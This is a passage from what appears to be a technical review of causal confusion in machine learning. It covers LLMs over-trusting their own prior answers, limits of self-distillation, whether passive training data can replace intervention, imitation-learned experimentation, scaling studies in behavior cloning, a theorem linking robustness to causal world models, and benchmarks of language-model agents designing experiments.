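Testing this requires varying whether a model sees its own answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let them change their answer in a second turn. In that turn, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with its first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

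Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also became more confident after seeing their own answers. The question was the same in both turns, so the visible answer contained no new information about the city. Self-delusion would explain these results, but the models could also have learned in training to stay consistent with their earlier replies, whether or not they treat them as evidence. The models also gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with them, so their errors didn't all favor the first answer.

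In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on bandits with ten arms. They generated the earlier choices at random and repeated the last one up to 100 times, so the number of repetitions was unrelated to which arm was best. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. The larger model instead preferred the best arm it had already tried too strongly, and in 50 steps of its own play it tried only 65% of the arms on average.

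Schmied and colleagues compare the smaller model's behavior to the copycat problem in behavior cloning. Reinforcement learning on the models' own play increased exploration, which would be expected if training on a model's own actions corrects the error. But the models could also have learned from the rewards to explore more without changing how they interpret their past choices. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

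More recent work uses a language model with extra information as the expert. In on-policy self-distillation, one model plays both roles. The student sees a problem and writes a solution, and the teacher, which also sees a reference solution, assigns probabilities to each next token. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that if training minimizes forward KL, the best the student can do is average the teacher's probabilities over all the reference solutions that fit what the student sees. The remaining loss equals the information that the teacher's next token carries about the hidden solution. In the two-box problem, the average is 50% for each box, and the remaining loss is one bit. On-policy training can't remove this loss, because the student still can't see the solution. The loss isn't due to self-delusion,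 since the student trains on its own text.

Hossain and colleagues cut off the student's solutions partway and had both teacher and student finish them. With Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37% when the original solution had failed, compared with 99% and 95% when it had succeeded. So the teacher relied on the reference mainly in the failed solutions, which made up about 70% of the training data. Standard self-distillation raised scores by 3.05 points for the 1.7B model but only 0.14 for the 8B model. Training only on solutions with correct final answers raised them by 3.2 to 3.8 points at every size.

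This difference probably has other causes besides missing information. Most of the failed solutions had reached the length limit without giving an answer, so they were poor training examples anyway. The teacher's advantage on failed solutions shrank from 40 points with the 1.7B model to 17 with the 4B model. If hidden information were the main obstacle, self-distillation should have worked better with the larger model, but the gain from self-distillation shrank too.

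Other results also suggest that the kind of hidden information matters. *DOPD* (2026) finds that giving extra information only to the teacher helps slightly at first but makes the student worse later in training. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a study in which self-distillation worked when the teacher's extra information was a rule that applied to every input, such as a system prompt, and failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to a problem. A student can learn a rule that stays the same across examples, but the answer to one problem doesn't tell it the answer to another.

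## Whether enough passive data can replace intervention

Developers train language models and robot policies on ever larger and more varied records, partly in the hope that size and variety will remove problems such as causal confusion. Critics of this hope argue that a model trained only to predict a fixed dataset will stay causally confused however large the dataset gets. Their argument has five premises:

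1. Training minimizes the average prediction error on the dataset.
2. The dataset leaves out some causes. Even the best predictor then makes errors, and it can reduce them by using correlations that the missing causes produce.
3. These correlations differ between environments, and the dataset doesn't mark which environment each example came from.
4. People will use the model to act, and its actions will lead to situations where the correlations no longer hold.
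5. Later training won't fully repair the fault.

The critics consider the last premise the most important and the least certain. The argument also depends heavily on the second premise, because if the record contained every cause of the target, the best predictor could rely on those causes alone.

### What a bigger dataset averages over

Suppose a language model learns from the answers on two programming forums. Experts write half the answers on forum A and a tenth of those on forum B. They include sample code 80% of the time, and novices do so 20% of the time. An expert's answer works 90% of the time and a novice's 30%, with or without code. The record doesn't show who is an expert, and the forums have equal numbers of answers:

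| | Forum A | Forum B | Both, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with code that work | 78% | 48% | 68% |
| Answers without code that work | 42% | 32% | 36% |
| Effect of adding code to an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without information about which forum an answer came from, a model learns the values in the last column. These are wrong for both forums, no matter how many answers the model is trained on. They would be right only for a forum with the same share of experts as the pooled data.

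Labels for the two forums would correct the predictions but wouldn't remove the confounding. On forum A, answers with code would still work 36 points more often than answers without it, although the code makes no difference. On the other forum, the apparent benefit is only 17 points. Some learning methods look for relations that stay the same across environments, and they would treat this variation as evidence that the relation isn't causal. But a real effect can also vary, for instance if readers of one forum are better at using sample code, so the labels can't establish whether code helps.

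The critics' third premise therefore covers two problems, and environment labels fully solve only one of them. It is also unclear how much harm a missing label would do. One skeptic's examples of hidden variables are a text's web address and the memory limits of the computer a program was written for. The skeptic sees no reason why either should make a model dangerous rather than just less useful, and thinks many small, unrelated hidden variables would be less worrying than one that affects the whole dataset.

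### Can a model infer the hidden cause?

In the online discussion thread *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* ("OOD" means out of distribution), a commenter objects that deep networks can learn variables nobody recorded. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream tend to appear together in the data, a network might learn to represent their common cause, the weather, even if the data contain no weather records.

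In the forum example, a network could infer expertise from an author's writing style. Suppose the style depends only on expertise and indicates it correctly 90% of the time. Among forum A's answers in an expert style, 88% of those with code work, compared with 72% of those without. Among answers in a novice style, the figures are 48% and 32%. Within each style, the misleading gap shrinks from 36 points to about 17. If style revealed expertise perfectly, the gap would vanish, and a model that minimized its prediction error would give the code no weight.

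A model can reduce confounding by inferring a hidden cause, such as a writer's expertise, and richer data make this easier. But the improvement may not carry over when the model writes an answer itself. The model then generates the style, so treating that style as a sign of expertise would be self-delusion.

The commenter grants that finding a hidden cause doesn't make it possible to change it, and gives the example of Gregor Mendel, who inferred that heredity works through discrete factors long before anyone could edit genes. A defender of the critics' argument replies that Mendel needed interventions to discover those factors. On this view, a model trained on a fixed record can propose many hidden variables but can't determine which are real without environment labels or interventional data. That is correct when two causal models produce exactly the same data, as in the linear Gaussian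 examples, but it isn't true in general, because assumptions about noise or mechanisms sometimes make it possible to identify a structure from observational data.

### Causal knowledge from text

Language models are also trained on explanations of causes, including general principles, such as that correlation isn't causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. A model has to learn some of this to predict such text well. The forum data might include a post explaining that sample code doesn't make an answer correct, and a model could learn this from the post but not from the counts.

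*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains a language model to choose experiments, relying on the model's rough sense of how variables affect one another. It argues that a model absorbs this sense from scientific text because the writers understood the causes they described.

People who defend passive training add that most human knowledge of science also comes from reading. Others answer that children experiment constantly, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, and that this gives them a sense of causation no text can supply. But these experiments mostly teach simple physics and help less with uncertain relations among three or more variables, where adults often mistake correlation for causation unless they have studied the subject.

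The critics accept that models will learn to imitate human talk about causes, but they doubt that this knowledge reliably governs the models' other predictions. A model could explain confounding correctly and still treat sample code as a sign that its own answer is right. High scores on verbal tests don't rule this out, since Clarke and colleagues' random forest did well on CLadder without representing the causal graph.

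*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) raises a practical version of this doubt. When a language model proposes a causal arrow, a user can't easily tell whether it reflects data and stated assumptions or just an association in text. The paper concludes that models should help people choose methods, check data and understand results, but shouldn't supply causal arrows or conclusions. This is a sensible rule for analyzing a new dataset, but the paper doesn't show that the knowledge models take from text is usually wrong. ACE uses that knowledge only to decide which experiment to try next, so a bad guess wastes an experiment rather than producing a false conclusion.

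A related reply is that a causal model describes varied data more compactly than a long list of correlations does, so larger models should learn it. This is plausible when the misleading correlations fail somewhere in the data. But when a misleading correlation holds throughout the data, as it does on both forums, a model that ignores it predicts that data less accurately.

### Can later training repair the fault?

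Acting on a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some people expect training data to become so broad that little will be new to a model, but critics find this unlikely, especially if people want models to do tasks nobody has done before.

A more promising reply is that a confused model would fail at first, then correct itself by learning from its failures. The critics respond that further training of the same kind may only replace one set of correlations with another. If the model in the forum example trained on more answers from forum B, it would learn that answers with code work 48% of the time there. That is correct for forum B, but the model still wouldn't learn that adding code does nothing.

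The outcome is different if the model writes the answers and learns which ones work. By including code in some answers and not in others, for reasons unrelated to their quality, it would find no difference in success. This is reinforcement learning, which developers already use on many language models, so an argument about purely passive training doesn't fully apply to them. (It may also be easy to correct a model that has already learned the relevant features and just gives them the wrong weights. Retraining only its last layer might then be enough.)

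It is still unclear how much of this feedback a model needs. The forum example involves only one binary choice, but a general model has learned a vast number of correlations and will test only some of them in later training. A sudden change can also do damage before the model can learn from it.

People also disagree about what kind of risk any remaining confusion would pose. The opening comment in *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* treats it as mainly a capability problem. The commenter expects any system, however intelligent, to make some mistakes of this kind. A superintelligent system might be wrong about something critical to human survival, but the commenter considers this a minor danger compared with the other reasons it might kill people. A defender of the argument replies that the question is whether passive training on a large scale would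 produce such a system at all. The critics also worry that a system could be competent but confused about what its goal depends on, and so pursue the wrong thing effectively.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

The main counterexample to the critics' conclusion is an agent that trains passively but can experiment afterward. Lampinen and colleagues begin with a formal argument that splits such an agent's task into two stages:

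- **Experimenting.** An expert sets every variable in turn and observes the results. This routine is the same for every causal graph, so the agent can copy it without knowing the graph.
- **Acting.** The results are now in the agent's history, and the best action depends on them. The agent can learn how to get from results to action by ordinary supervised learning.

After the experiments, the agent has the information it needs to choose well. It could still choose badly if the routine didn't work on an unfamiliar graph, or if the agent couldn't interpret results unlike those in training.

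To test this, the team built an environment with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph, with new weights between −2 and 2 and new noise levels. Each variable had at most two direct causes. The agent could set any variable to −4 or 4, and saw all five values before and after. After five such experiments, the agent received a target variable and earned more reward the higher it pushed that variable.

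The expert set each variable once, starting from a random one and continuing in order, and then took the best action for the goal. A transformer learned to imitate the expert by behavior cloning. It never acted in the environment during training and never saw the same episode twice.

In training, D never affected E, directly or indirectly, though a common cause could make them correlate. In the test graphs, D strongly affected E, and in the harder of two tests, setting D was the best way to raise E. The agent had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing in its design indicated that D works like the others.

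The agent still earned close to the maximum reward in both tests. The team compared its final choices with those of four simpler rules:

- repeat the experiment that gave the target variable its highest value;
- repeat the experiment that changed the target most, with the sign reversed if the target fell;
- set the variable that correlates most strongly with the target;
- do the same after controlling for the other variables.

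The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. This suggests the agent had learned to work out causal relations from its experiments, including a relation that never appeared in training.

### What the agent needed

In follow-up tests, the team removed the agent's experiments from both training and testing, and the agent did much worse, even on graphs like those in training. Letting it watch the system without intervening helped a little, but its reward was still far below that of an agent that could experiment, because imitation hadn't taught it to infer causal structure from observations alone.

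Generalization also depended on the variety of graph structures in training. The agent generalized best with the 1,277 structures used in the main experiment, less well with 428, and poorly with 195, where it overfitted. It was fairly robust to a change in the mechanisms, earning more than 75% of the best possible reward when it was trained on linear systems and tested on nonlinear ones.

In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five relevant ones in each episode, and the expert experimented only on those. The agent learned to do the same, even for sets of five it had never seen together in training. It then used the results of its experiments to pursue its goal in graphs with new causal links.

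These results don't contradict the critics' claims about observational data, because the expert's records are full of interventions. The records also avoid a problem that affects many real demonstrations, in which the expert acts on information the learner can't see. Here the expert's experiments don't depend on the hidden graph, and its final action depends mostly on what the experiments have just revealed, so a learner that sees the same results is at little disadvantage. If the expert had skipped the experiments and acted on private knowledge of the graph, the learner would have been in the same position as someone imitating the expert in the two-box problem.

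So the agent learned a method from passive data and the facts about each new system from its own interventions. This shows that a passively trained agent can act well in an unfamiliar causal system. The method doesn't help an agent that can't experiment safely or must get its first action right.

### How explanations help

Lampinen and colleagues also used an environment in which the agent sees images. Objects differ in color, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these attributes, but it isn't told which attribute. In three practice trials, it can use a magic wand to change an object, for example to make it the only square, and then see whether picking it up earns a reward. In a final trial without the wand, each object is unique in a different attribute.

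The agent learned this task by imitation and could do it with new combinations of features. It also handled a harder arrangement in which it had to change one object and then pick up another. This arrangement applied to at most two of the three features in any training episode, but to all three in the test.

During training, the agents also had to predict short explanations, such as that the hidden feature was shape and the object was the only square one. Without this task, agents learned and generalized less readily.

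Explanations had a more striking effect in an experiment where the data were perfectly confounded. The rewarded object was unique in color, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. But the agents would presumably have followed a wrong explanation too, since nothing in their data could have corrected it.

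This result is relevant to the claim that text explains causation. The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token, on a simplified version of the task described in words. The prompt contained four complete examples in which the rewarded feature was one of two, such as color and shape. The team then tested the model on an episode where the third feature determined the reward. Chinchilla could solve these episodes only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and results were most reliable with both.

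The language result is weaker evidence than the agent experiments. Each prompt was the best of ten candidates, though the team selected it using only the features in the examples. Each condition used three prompts, and the model performed best when the expert in the examples tested the features in a fixed order. Each episode also had only three possible answers, so the experiments were easy to interpret.

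Pearl has argued that a system which only optimizes some property of observed data can't get beyond association, whatever the property is. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data may include interventions, and that explanations can supply the reference to the outside world that Pearl finds missing. They still expect models with some interactive training to develop more robust causal strategies than models trained only passively, and they regard confounding as a serious problem even for human scientists. Their causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and their agents could perform only a few kinds of experiment.

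### Does scale shift a policy toward the right causes?

Yue and colleagues ask whether causal confusion fades as models and datasets grow. Their first test resembles de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example. A network's inputs are whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three random numbers. It learns to imitate a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several frames, so past braking is also a good predictor of current braking.

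They measure how causal the learned policy is by

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

If the network brakes 90% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second, c is log 90, or about 4.5. If it brakes equally often in both, c is 0. A perfectly causal policy never brakes for the light alone, so c is infinite.

Networks with at least one nonlinear layer approached the causal solution, and deeper ones did so faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule would solve the task. This is surprising because the training problem for such a network is convex, so it has no suboptimal local minima. The failure may therefore be due to the length or settings of the training runs.

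The toy task doesn't test the critics' second premise, because the obstacle is always visible and fully determines what the driver does. The brake light gives the wrong prediction whenever braking starts or stops, so a network can reach zero error only by relying on the obstacle. The experiment shows that depth can help a network find the right cause when the data already identify it.

### The causality score for video games

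In the larger study, models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters play 3D video games from screen images. Each model also receives the player's past actions as input, so it can learn to repeat them. The training sets ranged from 6% to 100% of a dataset of about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours of play.

The causality score measures how much a model relies on the images. Random frames in a recording are replaced with frames from other scenes of the same game, while the actions are left unchanged. The score is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after this change. A model that only copied past actions would score zero.

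The score generally rose with model and dataset size, except with the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames. Yue and colleagues also saw severe copying when they had little data and predicted actions without a separate decoder network. Adding more data and a decoder greatly reduced the copying. They conclude that scaling up may be one practical remedy for causal confusion in behavior cloning.

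The score measures how much a policy relies on images, which isn't the same as whether it responds to the right cause. An image can contain both a pedestrian and a brake light, and replacing the frame changes both, so a policy that braked only for the light would still get a high score. Past actions can also be useful. The team found that models given past actions played more like people, for example by holding a key down over many frames.

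Another reason for caution is that the score kept rising after a model had begun to overfit. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames had a higher score than the same model trained on 500 million. The trend with dataset size appears when each model is measured at its lowest test loss.

Performance in two simple test games improved less regularly than the score:

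| Parameters | Seconds per lap, hovercraft race | Hits scored minus hits taken, shooter |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 |

The largest model was clearly best in the shooter and tied for best in the race, but each figure is an average of only three runs. Evaluators also preferred the largest model in blind comparisons of recordings from commercial games, but they were the researchers themselves. None of these results shows that better causal understanding, rather than better prediction in general, produced the improvement.

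The team also fitted the largest model's test loss as a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. In this fit, each doubling of the data removes about 15% of the loss above the floor. The floor corresponds to a perplexity of 1.11, where 1 would mean perfect prediction of the player's key presses. If the fit holds, no amount of data would let a model of this size predict the key presses perfectly. Hidden causes are one possible reason, as the critics' second premise requires, but limited model capacity and the randomness of human play would have the same effect.

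The dataset also included some human corrections, so the study can't show what scale achieves without them.

### Robustness requires a causal model

The experiments so far cover particular changes between training and use. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that can handle a very large set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, regardless of how it learned.

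In this setup, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's value. Examples are setting it to a constant, adding a fixed amount, or flipping a yes to a no. Mixtures, in which one of several such changes happens with given probabilities, also count.

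The main theorem is that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that affect utility. A second theorem covers nearly optimal agents, whose regret is at most a small δ. Their policies determine an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, though it may lack weak causal links. Conversely, a third theorem shows that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

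The proof recovers the model by watching for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella. It earns 1 for having one in the rain or for leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. It can't see the weather, but it knows that someone will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and the best agent starts taking the umbrella when this reaches one half. An agent that switches at q = 0.375 therefore behaves as if

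p = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, the switching point is less exact, and the same calculation gives a value of p between about 0.16 and 0.24. We can find causal links in a similar way. If setting the humidity changes the switching point, the agent's behavior implies that humidity affects rain. If forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't change it, the behavior implies that the barometer has no effect on rain.

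### What the theorem implies about training data

An agent can't have this kind of robustness unless its training data and assumptions are enough to identify the causal model. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a symptom appears in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, so half the people with the symptom have the disease. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether each person has the disease, regardless of its usual causes. If the disease causes the symptom, the chance of disease given the symptom rises to 90%. If the symptom causes the disease, the chance stays at 50%, because the symptom no longer influences who is ill.

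Both causal models fit the original data, so a learner with no other information can't guarantee good decisions after the shift, however many records it has. This supports the critics' view that more data of the same kind isn't enough.

The missing information could come from sources other than the learner's own interventions, such as a published experiment, a textbook explanation, several labeled environments or a correct assumption about the noise. The replies about text and hidden variables are therefore compatible with the theorem, as long as those sources identify the causal structure. The theorem also shows that someone could reconstruct the causal graph from the agent's policies, but it doesn't require a network to contain an explicit graph.

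Two conditions limit how far the theorem applies to deployed systems. The agent must have a policy that does well under each mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. A product that faces only a few kinds of change could manage with much less causal knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect its utility. Classification fits this assumption, but driving doesn't, because a car's movements affect what happens next. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the policies discussed in earlier sections.

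Success on a limited set of tests is also weaker than the robustness that the theorem assumes. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a language model to propose causal mechanisms and a statistical method to plan experiments. Its models predict the outcomes of held-out interventions, but the paper, citing Richens and Everitt's result, states that a finite number of such tests doesn't establish that the system has identified the true causal structure.

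### Language models that run experiments

If language models can learn a method of experimenting from passive training, they should be able to apply it to systems that no text describes. Recent benchmarks test whether they can.

*CausaLab* (2026) is one environment for such tests. An agent receives old measurements of an invented crystal's properties and the frequency it produces. The agent can then change the properties of one crystal a limited number of times and observe the results, after which it must predict the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same hidden causal model. Because the crystals and their laws are artificial, the agent can't succeed by recalling causal facts from its training text.

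*Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026) also removes clues that the variables' meanings could give the agent. Its tasks have four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the agent designs a single experiment. The harder levels require it to use a series of experiments, then to balance cost against statistical power, and finally to resolve conflicting evidence without help.

Language-model agents did much better at drawing conclusions from well-chosen evidence than at collecting the evidence themselves. An analysis of their actions traced 94.5% of their mistakes to experimental design and the rest to inference. This may somewhat overstate the difference, because an agent that runs the wrong experiment never gets the chance to draw the right conclusion from a good one. But tests that removed parts of the task supported the same diagnosis.

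This pattern limits how far Lampinen and colleagues' result extends to general language models. Their agent saw unlimited demonstrations of an expert experimenting on five variables, and a fixed routine was enough to reveal the causal structure. But a benchmark agent has to decide which variables to change, how many measurements to take and when to stop. Scientific papers usually report the experiments that worked and give less detail about the alternatives the researchers rejected, so models may learn inference from text better than they learn experimental design.

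Some of the weakness is easy to reduce, since giving the agents basic statistical tools substantially improved results for several model families. Advanced tools added little when a model lacked basic skills, presumably because sophisticated analysis can't make up for an experiment that varied the wrong variable.
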